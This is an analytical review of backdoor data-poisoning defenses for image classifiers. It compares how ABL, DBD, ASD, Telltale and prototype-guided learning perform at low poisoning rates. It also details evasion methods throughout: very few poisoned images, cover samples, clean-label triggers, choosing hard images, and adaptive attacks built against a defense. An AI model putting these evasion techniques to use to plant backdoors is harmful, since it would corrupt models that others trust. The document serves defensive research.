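Low-loss isolation works only if the lowest losses belong mostly to poisoned images. An attacker can prevent this and still have a working backdoor, either by poisoning very few images or by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. In both cases the network learns the backdoor later, so a defense that flags the images the network fits earliest will flag clean images instead of poisoned ones.

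### A patch on 150 images

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Wei Guo and colleagues compared eight existing defenses by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with either 5% or 0.3% of the images poisoned (2,500 or 150 images). One of their triggers, a six-by-six-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, was almost as effective at the lower rate. On an undefended network, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 100% at the higher rate.

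The table gives recall and then the false positive rate for six of the defenses.

| Defense | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% / 1% | 2% / 5% |
| Progressive isolation | 95% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| ASD | 100% / 47% | 12% / 50% |
| The Victim and The Beneficiary | 100% / 19% | 65% / 36% |
| Confusion training | 100% / 23% | 100% / 41% |
| DBD | 99% / 47% | 100% / 49% |

Of the other two defenses, CBD flags no samples, but Guo and colleagues report that it also did much worse at 0.3%. EBD, which looks for images whose features change a lot when the defender crops, rotates or recolors them, found essentially all the patched images at both rates. ABL's recall collapsed in the same way for a trigger made of high-frequency noise.

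In this test, progressive isolation used ABL's isolated images as its seed set, only about three of which were poisoned, and it found none of the 150 poisoned images. Its original tests did not cover this case because their seed sets always contained at least 100 poisoned images.

### Slow fitting and small numbers

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, there are only 150 poisoned images, so an isolated set of 500 images can be at most 30% poisoned, even with a perfect ranking. Guo and colleagues ran ABL with an isolation rate of 5%, or 2,500 images, which lowers the limit to 6%.

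These limits apply only to precision. A set of 2,500 could hold all 150 poisoned images, so their small number cannot explain why ABL caught about three of them, when a random draw would have caught seven or eight.

The low recall must come from slower fitting, since a rarer trigger moves the weights less in each step. To measure fitting, Guo and colleagues calculated the chance that a random poisoned image had a lower loss than a random clean one after ten epochs of training. For the patch, this chance was above 50% at both rates but smaller at 0.3%. Patched images still tended to have a lower loss than clean ones, but hardly any were among the lowest 5%. This can happen when the network has already fitted thousands of easy clean images. For example, if the poisoned images ranked evenly between 10,000th and 30,000th out of 50,000, the chance would be about 60%, but ABL would find none of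 them.

Isolating fewer images would not have helped. Isolating only the 150 images with the lowest loss would raise the maximum possible precision to 100%, but those 150 could include at most the three or so poisoned images that were among the lowest 2,500.

### Unlearning a set that is almost entirely clean

With 2,500 images isolated and 47,500 left, ABL's unlearning gives each isolated image 19 times the weight of each remaining one. The three patched images that ABL isolated therefore count as much as 57 remaining images, while the 147 patched images it missed keep reinforcing the backdoor. If the network is equally confident on all 150 patched images, the reinforcement is about 2.6 times as strong as the unlearning.

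ABL also unlearns the other 2,497 isolated images, which are clean. The closest measurement of the damage comes from running ABL on unpoisoned data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* found that this lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 83.9% on GTSRB. Li and colleagues had measured a loss of less than one point on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, so the damage depends heavily on implementation details. At a very low poisoning rate, a defender could end up with a less accurate model that still has the backdoor.

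### Why high loss holds up better

DBD missed about 25 of the 2,500 patched images at a 5% poisoning rate and none of the 150 at 0.3%. A low poisoning rate should make DBD's task easier if the labels are false. The network is less likely to learn the trigger when few images carry it, and a false label contradicts its image however many images are poisoned.

The cost is that at least 24,850 of DBD's 25,000 suspects are clean, although they stay in training without their labels.

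ASD also flags half the training set and treats a high loss as suspicious for its first 90 epochs, yet it caught only 12% of the patched images, when a random half would have caught 50%. The meta-split is the likely cause, because 150 images may be too few for the temporary copy of the model to learn the trigger in one epoch. The poisoned images would then enter the clean pool with their false labels. Measuring ASD's recall before the meta-split would test this explanation, but Guo and colleagues don't report it.

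### ABL at a poisoning rate of 1%

Li and colleagues also tested ABL with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and 1% isolated, and it worked well. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense, 1% poisoned | ABL, 1% poisoned | ABL, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | 97.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Blend | 99.5% | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Input-aware | 99.9% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
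| SIG | 62.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Label-consistent | 54.4% | 0% | 0% |

The loss on BadNets images falls more slowly at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%, but ABL did at least as well at 1%, probably because few poisoned images remain outside the isolated set. If 400 of the 500 isolated images are poisoned, only 100 poisoned images are left to reinforce the backdoor, and unlearning is 396 times as strong as relearning. At 10%, unlearning is at most 11 times as strong.

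The two groups' experiments differ in much more than the poisoning rate.

| | Li and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images at the lowest rate | 500 | 150 |
| Network | WideResNet-16-1 | ResNet-18 |
| Epochs before isolation | 20 | 10 |
| Learning rate before isolation | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Isolated images | 500 | 2,500 |
| Training after isolation | 60 epochs on all images | 180 epochs on the other 95% |
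| Unlearning | 20 epochs, combined with training on the rest | 10 epochs on the isolated images only |

In the rerun, the network trained for half as many epochs before isolation, at a tenth of the learning rate. That was enough to learn a patch on 2,500 images, since ABL caught 95% of them, but a patch on 150 images might have needed longer. Some of the failure at 0.3% may come from isolating too early. Isolating later also has a drawback, because more clean images reach a low loss in the meantime. Neither group varied the schedule at a low poisoning rate, so we can't tell from these two results at what rate ABL stops working.

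### Other tests at 1% and below

Other defenses that depend on early learning also did well at 1%. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* trains on a selected subset of the data, the coreset. At lower poisoning rates, the average losses on poisoned and clean samples were closer together in the first epochs. At 1%, this slightly raised the risk that several poisoned samples would enter the coreset, but attacks still succeeded less than 5% of the time. The removable side branch in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* also stopped BadNets and Blend at 1%. Clean accuracy was somewhat lower than at higher rates, because the branch was less able to separate a weak backdoor from easy clean images and absorbed some of those images too.

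Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a poisoning rate between 1% and 0.3% in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*. Their detector, Telltale, needs no trusted images and uses each sample's loss from late in training instead of early.

1. Train a network normally and record every sample's loss after each epoch.
2. Keep only the epochs after the loss on held-out data has leveled off, for example the last 28 of 120.
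3. Compress each remaining loss curve with a small neural network, then apply a Fourier transform, which describes how the curve fluctuates.
4. Group the results with a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups in advance, so that clean data can form a single group.

With BadNets on CIFAR-10, Telltale found 98.3% of the poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.5% at 5%, and it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean images at both rates. At 0.5%, it missed about four of 250 poisoned images and flagged about 110 clean ones. The loss curves still contain enough information to identify most poisoned images at this rate, but extracting it takes more than a threshold. In a test at 1% without the Fourier transform, recall fell to 83.3% and the false positive rate rose to 40.1%.

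Telltale also worked on text, finding 99.4% of the poisoned examples in a set of film reviews at a 3% poisoning rate and 95.4% in a set of short questions at 1%. Both tests used small classifiers trained for one task. *GradSentry* (2026) looks for poisoned examples when fine-tuning large language models, but it uses the gradient each example produces rather than the loss, so its results provide little evidence of how well loss would work there.

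### How cover samples slow the backdoor down

Cover samples contain the trigger but keep their true labels, so training on them pushes the network to ignore the trigger and classify by the rest of the image. This counteracts the poisoned samples, which push it to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present. Suppose an attacker blends a faint pattern into 300 images, labels 150 of them "airplane", and leaves the true labels on the rest. About half of the dogs with the pattern are then labeled "airplane" and half "dog", and the network can tell the two groups apart only by the details of individual photographs.

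Until the network memorizes those details, it can do no better than give each of the two labels a probability of one half. The loss on the poisoned dogs then averages 0.69, far above that of an easy clean image. With p poisoned and c cover samples of the same kind, this lower limit is

−log( p / (p + c) ).

The limit is 1.10 with two cover samples for each poisoned one. It depends only on this ratio, so poisoning more images does not lower it if the attacker adds cover samples in proportion.

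A backdoor would be of little use if it left the network unsure whether an image showed a dog or an airplane. Qi and colleagues' adaptive-blend attack avoids this by using a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Each training image with the trigger contains only part of the pattern, in a fainter form. At test time the attacker applies the whole pattern at greater strength, which can make the network confidently predict the target class. The attack is still weaker than one that uses a patch. On undefended networks, Guo and colleagues measured success rates of 82% at a 5% poisoning rate and 51% at 0.3%.

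ABL and progressive isolation found none of the adaptive-blend images at either rate. At 5%, picking as many images at random as ABL isolates would have caught about 125 of the 2,500. After ten epochs, a random poisoned image had a higher loss than a random clean one more often than not, the opposite of what ABL assumes. Chen, Wu and Zhou had reported that progressive isolation stops this attack, but Guo and colleagues found that it works only if the attacker leaves out the cover samples.

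ASD caught 39% of the poisoned images at the higher poisoning rate and 33% at the lower, again fewer than picking half the images at random would catch. DBD caught 97% and 100%. As with the patch, the poisoned images have false labels and the network learns the trigger slowly, which suits a defense that looks for high loss.

Gao, Peng and colleagues ran the attack with 0.3% poisoned images and 0.3% cover samples. Telltale found 95.3% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the clean ones. This is a good result for so few poisoned images, although about 980 of the roughly 1,120 flagged images would be clean. Discarding those clean images would be harmless, since they are only 2% of the training set, but unlearning them might do harm.

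Cover samples are also used in backdoors that work only on images from one class. Gao, Peng and colleagues made a network classify airplanes with a white square as automobiles, and added cover samples from the other classes so that it would ignore the square on those images. With 1% of the data poisoned and 2% used as cover samples, the attack succeeded on 96.5% of airplanes, and the network misclassified only 2.3% of triggered images from other classes as automobiles. Here the network can tell poisoned images from cover samples, but only by learning the combination of airplane and square. The poisoned images often had higher loss than clean ones, so they would be hard to find with ABL's rule.

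### Do WaNet and the input-aware attack benefit from this?

Both attacks add extra, correctly labeled images, which may help explain why the attacks often survive ABL. At a 10% poisoning rate, WaNet adds two of these for each poisoned image. If a network could not at first tell WaNet's exact warp from the disturbed warp in the extra images, the loss on poisoned images would stay near 1.10 until the network learned the difference. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* says the extra images make the backdoor harder to capture in its side branch.

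This is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the paper's reruns of ABL, WaNet still succeeded 76.1% of the time on GTSRB but only 1.5% on CIFAR-100. The extra images alone are therefore not enough to protect the attack. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the training set, so a trigger in 10% of the images is ten times as common as any class, and the network may learn it quickly despite the extra images.

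WaNet's trigger itself is also hard to learn. Gao, Peng and colleagues could not get a high success rate with 1% of the data poisoned and had to use 5%. Guo and colleagues reached a success rate of only 65% at 5% poisoning. Running WaNet with and without the extra images and comparing the loss curves would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A defense for both conditions

Guo and colleagues propose a defense, prototype-guided robust learning, that does not require knowing whether the network will learn the trigger early or late. It starts from 100 trusted images, ten per class, and combines two checks.

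1. Train for five epochs on the trusted images alone. Then average the network's features over the trusted images of each class to get one "prototype" per class.
2. For each image in the training set, find the closest prototype. Train on the image only if that prototype's class matches the image's label.
3. Compare the image's features with those of the trusted images in its labeled class, and give it a weight between −1 and 1. Images far from the trusted ones get negative weights, so the network unlearns them until it stops predicting their labels.
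4. Continue for another 50 epochs, updating the weights every five.

The label check in step 2 also spreads its matches roughly evenly over the classes. Otherwise, a poorly trained network can match nearly every image to the same prototype. In a test with the patch, removing this constraint lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 16% and raised attack success from 1% to 99%.

The two checks fail under different conditions, as their recall shows.

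| | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive-blend, 5% | Adaptive-blend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label check alone | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% |
| Weights alone | 98% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% |

The label check works as long as the network has not learned the trigger, because an image of a dog with the trigger is then closest to the "dog" prototype. Cover samples delay that learning, which helps the defender. Guo and colleagues confirmed this at a 5% poisoning rate by training with the label check on the same patch attack, with and without cover samples. The network learned the backdoor without cover samples, but when they were included, the loss on poisoned images stayed well above the loss on clean ones. The weights work when poisoned images form their own group in the network's features, and a few poisoned images with cover samples do not form one.

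With the patch at 0.3%, ABL missed the poisoned images because the network had not fitted them early enough, yet the network still learned the trigger soon enough to defeat the label check. A backdoor that a network learns at about the same pace as the clean classes can therefore escape both a search for low-loss samples and a defense that relies on the backdoor being learned late.

With both checks, each attack in the comparison succeeded less than 2% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. The defense wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the clean images. At the lower poisoning rate, it missed about 21 of the 150 adaptive-blend images, too few for that attack to work. Training took 4.4 hours, 0.6 hours longer than without a defense.

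The defense's main requirement is its set of trusted images. With only one per class, it still kept the patch attack's success rate to 1%, but it flagged 7% of the clean images and clean accuracy fell to 87%. Guo and colleagues varied the number of trusted images but did not test sets that contained poisoned ones. A poisoned image among the ten for a class would shift that class's prototype and make other poisoned images look closer to the trusted ones, so the defense could be vulnerable to the kind of contamination that defeated ASD.

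They also attacked their own defense, assuming an attacker who knows the algorithm, the training data and the network. The attacker repeatedly trains a model with the defense and adjusts a trigger generator until triggered images have features close to those of the target class. The poisoned images all come from the target class, so the label check does not flag them. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. But the same triggers succeeded 64% of the time when the defense trained on clean data, so the poisoning added only two percentage points. The triggers mostly exploit weaknesses that ordinary networks already have, which no filter on the training data could remove.

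## Clean-label attacks

Guo and colleagues designed an attack against their own defense. It got past the label check by poisoning only images of the target class, and all clean-label attacks have this advantage. Correct labels can hide poisoned samples from searches for either low or high losses, though for different reasons.

### Little error left to learn from

In the logistic model, a trigger of strength a in a fraction r of the training set adds ηra²/2 to the margin of a poisoned sample in the first step. The 1/2 is the error at the start, when every label has a probability of one half. If the labels of the poisoned samples later have a probability p, one step adds

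ηr(1 − p)a².

The factor 1 − p is the remaining error. In a clean-label attack, the ordinary features raise p, which shrinks this factor even if the model has learned nothing about the trigger. The table uses η = 1, a = 3 and r = 1%. It assumes the model has already learned the ordinary features, which give a typical image a margin of 3 in favor of its true class.

| Poisoned images | Margin from ordinary features | Probability of the label | Loss | Margin the trigger adds in the next step |
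|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical airplanes labeled "airplane" | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Hard airplanes labeled "airplane" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.045 |
| Dogs labeled "airplane" | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.086 |

The model learns the trigger about twenty times as fast from mislabeled dogs as from typical airplanes. The backdoor works at test time only if the trigger outweighs the score of −3 that an ordinary dog gets. With false labels, the loss on the poisoned samples stays high until the trigger outweighs that score or the model memorizes the images. With correct labels, their loss is 0.05 before the trigger has any weight, the same as for thousands of clean airplanes. A low-loss filter can then find the poisoned images only if the trigger is common or strong enough to lower their loss further.

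Attackers can restore some of the error by poisoning images that are hard to recognize. The label-consistent attack distorts its images to make them harder to recognize. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, instead choose images that are already unusual for their class. In the table, the trigger gains about ten times as much per step on hard airplanes as on typical ones. The hard airplanes also start with a higher loss, so a defense that isolates low-loss samples very early could miss them. Their loss may not stay high for long, because Turner and colleagues saw low losses throughout training.

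Clean-label attackers cannot easily add cover samples. Guo and colleagues added them to a clean-label attack that had succeeded 99% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate and 69% of the time at 0.3%, and its success rate fell to 2% at both poisoning rates. If the poisoned images are all airplanes, the cover samples have to come from other classes. They then train the network to ignore the trigger on the images the attacker wants it to misclassify, and the poisoned airplanes produce too little error to counteract this.

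### Why high loss can miss them

DBD and the first stages of ASD detect poisoned images by finding labels that don't match the image. In a clean-label attack, an airplane image with a trigger is correctly labeled "airplane". If the network recognizes the airplane, the loss is low, so the image enters the clean pool with its label, and later training can associate the trigger with "airplane". The label check in Guo and colleagues' defense has the same weakness, and when used alone, it found essentially none of the poisoned images in their clean-label attack.

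Removing labels is also less useful against clean-label attacks. If a dog image with the trigger has been mislabeled, a clean network's own prediction corrects the label. But if the image shows an airplane with the trigger, the network predicts "airplane", which is the label the attacker left in place. Training on that prediction can therefore link the trigger to the target class, just as training on the original label would.

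When Guo and colleagues tested their clean-label attack against the defense from *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, the defense put all the poisoned images into its suspect pool but still failed to stop the attack. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which clean-label backdoors entered a model through the unlabeled part of semi-supervised training. This may explain the failure, though perhaps not fully, because the defense also gives less weight to predictions shared by the Victim, its poisoned model, which should have protected against the backdoor.

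### A trigger that enters self-supervised features

The attack in these tests adds a faint high-frequency pattern to airplane images. At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the airplane images in CIFAR-10 carry the pattern, and the attack succeeds 99% of the time on an undefended ResNet-18. At 0.3%, 150 airplane images carry it, and the success rate is 70%. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each defense found.

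| Defense | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 93% | 1% |
| Progressive isolation | 91% | 0% |
| ASD | 91% | 62% |
| DBD | 30% | 64% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 73% |
| Prototype-guided robust learning | 93% | 93% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, ABL did almost as well as it did against the patch with false labels, so correct labels do not protect an attack whose trigger is this common. At 0.3%, it found one or two of the 150 poisoned images, fewer than the seven or eight expected from a random draw of the same size. ASD found 62% of them, which is more than it found with the patch at this rate but only a little better than choosing half the images at random.

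DBD did worse than a random half split at the higher poisoning rate and better than one at 0.3%. After the defense, the attack succeeded more than 89% of the time at both rates. At 0.3%, the attack succeeded more often with DBD than without any defense.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to the self-supervised stage, citing earlier work that planted a backdoor in a feature extractor without using any labels. In a dirty-label attack, the trigger appears on dogs, ships and frogs, so training doesn't push the network to represent it near any one class, whereas in a clean-label attack every image with the trigger shows an airplane. When SimCLR makes two altered copies of such an image, both contain the airplane and the trigger, and the network can use either to match them. If the network's features for the two overlap, a dog with the trigger will have features close to those of airplanes, and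 a linear layer trained only on correct labels will classify it as an airplane.

This can happen only if the trigger survives the alterations. Guo and colleagues measured how far an image's features move under the alterations that EBD uses, such as rotation. The measure separated poisoned images from clean ones when the trigger was a small patch, but not when it was a high-frequency pattern spread over the whole image. DBD may therefore stop a clean-label attack much more easily if the attack uses a small or fragile patch.

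### SIG and the label-consistent attack under ABL

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the success rate of SIG from 99.5% to 0.1% and that of the label-consistent attack from 99.8% to 0%. Li and colleagues list a poisoning rate of 10% for both attacks. If that means 10% of the whole training set, all 5,000 airplane images carried the trigger, and ABL faced a much easier test than a realistic attack would pose.

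The 10% poisoning rate in "Anti-Backdoor Learning" may be a share of the target class rather than of the whole training set, which would mean 500 images on CIFAR-10. The paper lists the same 10% for SIG on GTSRB, where it cannot be a share of the training set because the target class has only about 4% of the images, according to the rates that Nguyen and colleagues give for an attack on the same class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also suggests the smaller number. With ABL, it was 88.3% under SIG and 89.0% under the label-consistent attack, about the same as on unpoisoned data. If every training airplane had been altered, a network that then unlearned 500 of them should have struggled with the unaltered airplanes that make up a tenth of the test set.

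One result supports the larger number, 5,000. At a listed rate of 1%, SIG succeeded 62% of the time without a defense, close to the 60.5% that Nguyen and colleagues measured with 500 images, which is 1% of the whole training set. If Li and colleagues counted their 1% and 10% rates the same way, 10% would mean 5,000 images. The match could be a coincidence, because the two groups used different networks and may have used stripes of different strength. The evidence does not settle how many images carried the trigger, so it is unclear how demanding the test was.

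### Tests with a quarter of the class poisoned

Gao and colleagues used the label-consistent attack on 25% of the target class, which is 1,250 images on CIFAR-10. From VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, they took images of 30 people. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
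| ImageNet subset | 42.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| VGGFace2 | 98.9% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

All three defenses worked against the clean-label attack on every dataset. On the face dataset, it was the easiest of the six attacks for ABL to defend against; the five dirty-label attacks still succeeded between 20% and 97% of the time, even though Gao and colleagues had searched for the best γ. The distortion in the clean-label attack may explain the difference. It weakens the ordinary features, so the patch becomes the easiest way to predict the label and the network may learn it early.

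DBD and ASD may owe part of their success to MixMatch, which both use in training and which blends pairs of images and their labels, rather than to isolation. Gao and colleagues also tested CutMix, a training method that pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, but has no step for finding poisoned samples. CutMix reduced the success rate of the label-consistent attack to 1.1%, while all five dirty-label attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. An attack that cannot survive such mixing would fail even if many poisoned images entered the clean pool.

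However, isolation does matter for ASD. Its warm-up normally adds ten images per class to the clean pool every five epochs. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the pool faster, many poisoned images entered it and the defense failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. At the normal speed, the defense still worked when they varied the number of poisoned images. The attack succeeded 3.1% of the time with 0.6% of the training set poisoned, and never with 5% poisoned.

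### A case where DBD fails

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* tested the same attack with more poisoned images, poisoning half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. These are the attack success rates with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ABL | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
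| CBD | 0.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| HARVEY | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DBD | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The three defenses that rely on early learning of the backdoor succeeded in every case. DBD failed on CIFAR-10, where the paper reports that its suspect pool held 50.5% of the poisoned images, about as many as a random half of the training set would. DBD also failed on Tiny-ImageNet, but this is weaker evidence that correct labels cause it to fail, because it failed against every dirty-label attack there too.

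DBD's reported recall of 50.5% is doubtful. Combined with the reported precision, it implies about 5,000 poisoned images, which would be the whole class instead of half. The whole class cannot have been poisoned in HARVEY's run, because HARVEY removed 99.9% of the poisoned images and would have had almost no airplanes left to train on. Its accuracy could then not have exceeded 90%, but it reached 93.5%. The paper also lists exactly the same recall and precision for DBD with a second, smaller network, which would be a remarkable coincidence for separate runs. DBD failed whether or not these figures are right, since the attack succeeded 100% of the time with both networks.

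On GTSRB, DBD put all the poisoned images into the suspect pool and stopped the attack, so correctly labeled poisoned images can still have a high loss. The attack distorts its images, and on traffic signs the distortion may have moved their features far enough from the target class to make the labels look wrong. Gao and colleagues' good results for DBD could have the same cause. SIG and the high-frequency pattern do not deliberately disguise the object in the image, so their poisoned images should be harder for DBD to isolate.

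### What unlearning does to the target class

ABL stopped the label-consistent attack in all these tests, but it sometimes greatly reduced clean accuracy. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, ABL lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 79.4%, the lowest accuracy among the six attacks on that network. Gao and colleagues measured a drop from 94.4% to 86.6%. On GTSRB, they measured 90.4% under this attack and at least 96.2% under each of the other five.

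Unlearning clean-label samples can damage the target class, likely because their labels are correct. When ABL unlearns a dog labeled "airplane", it pushes the network away from a wrong answer. When it unlearns a poisoned airplane labeled "airplane", it weakens the link between the trigger and the class, but also the link between airplanes and their correct label. This can happen even if every isolated sample is poisoned. The damage is not inevitable, since accuracy on VGGFace2 fell by only half a point and Li and colleagues saw no loss on CIFAR-10.

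HARVEY, which discards the images it flags, also flagged more clean images under this attack. Its precision and recall on GTSRB imply that it discarded about 1,050 clean images, compared with fewer than 250 under each dirty-label attack. A reference model that learns the target class from correctly labeled images probably also gives a low loss to clean images of that class.

### Attacks that barely work

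A defense can look successful because the attack was weak. On the ImageNet subset, the label-consistent attack succeeded only 42.8% of the time before Gao and colleagues applied any defense, so reducing that rate to near zero is less impressive than achieving the same result on CIFAR-10.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the result depends on the trigger, the dataset and the network. They poisoned a random 10% of the target class without changing the labels.

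| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 45.0% | 78.4% | 5.8% |
| Blend | 37.6% | 23.8% | 41.5% |
| SIG | 60.5% | 45.5% | 48.1% |

The patch attack hardly works on GTSRB, so almost any defense would appear to stop it. When an attack has a moderate success rate, a small change in training could lower that rate without isolating any samples, as CutMix did even with an attack that had worked 99.9% of the time. In such cases, recall is more informative than the success rate because it measures the share of poisoned images the defense found.

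Researchers sometimes strengthen an attack so that it can usefully test a defense. Guo and colleagues tested theirs against Combat, a clean-label attack that uses a generator to adapt its trigger to each image. At its original strength, Combat succeeded less than 32% of the time, so they raised the strength setting from 0.08 to 1.0. It then succeeded 92% of the time without a defense and 0% with theirs. The higher success rate makes this a more demanding test, but a stronger trigger may also be easier to detect.

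### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also strengthen a clean-label attack without changing the trigger, by choosing which images to poison. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who supplies images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network. The attacker passes the images through a publicly available pretrained network and scores each one by its average distance in feature space from its 50 nearest neighbors in the class. The attacker then adds the trigger to the images with the highest scores.

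On ResNet-18, a patch succeeded 30.8% of the time with 250 randomly chosen airplane images (0.5% of CIFAR-10) and 90.0% of the time with 250 selected this way. For SIG, the rate rose from 50.3% to 81.7%. The gains were smaller on GTSRB, where SIG's success rate rose from 47.6% to at most 54.9%.

The choice of which images to poison matters even more for Narcissus, in which the attacker optimizes the trigger in advance to resemble features of the target class. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned only 25 images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, and averaged three runs. Narcissus succeeded 13.1% of the time with easy images, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with hard ones. Guo and colleagues point out that such a trigger can also fool networks that never trained on it. In this test, that effect can explain at most about 13 points, the success rate with easy images. The rest depended on which images carried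 the trigger, so removing those images should help.

Finding the 25 Narcissus images by their low loss would be difficult. Even if ABL isolated all 25 at its usual isolation rate of 1%, the other 475 images in the isolated set would be clean. BaDLoss may be better suited because it compares whole loss curves. Alex and colleagues tested it against seven attacks, one at a time, including Narcissus with 25 poisoned images. The average success rate with BaDLoss was 4.0%, so the rate for Narcissus was at most 28%, even if the other six attacks never succeeded.

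In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested selective poisoning against two defenses that do not use training losses, fine-pruning and STRIP, and neither stopped the attack. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and checks whether the model's predictions stay suspiciously certain.

Selective poisoning might affect the two kinds of loss-based defense in opposite ways. Hard images start with a higher loss, which should help keep them out of ABL's early filter. But the attacker chooses them because their features differ from those of their class, and DBD gives such images a high loss. DBD might therefore put more of them into the suspect pool than it would with randomly chosen airplane images. They would stay in training without their labels, and the network could learn the trigger from them if it predicted "airplane" for them on its own.
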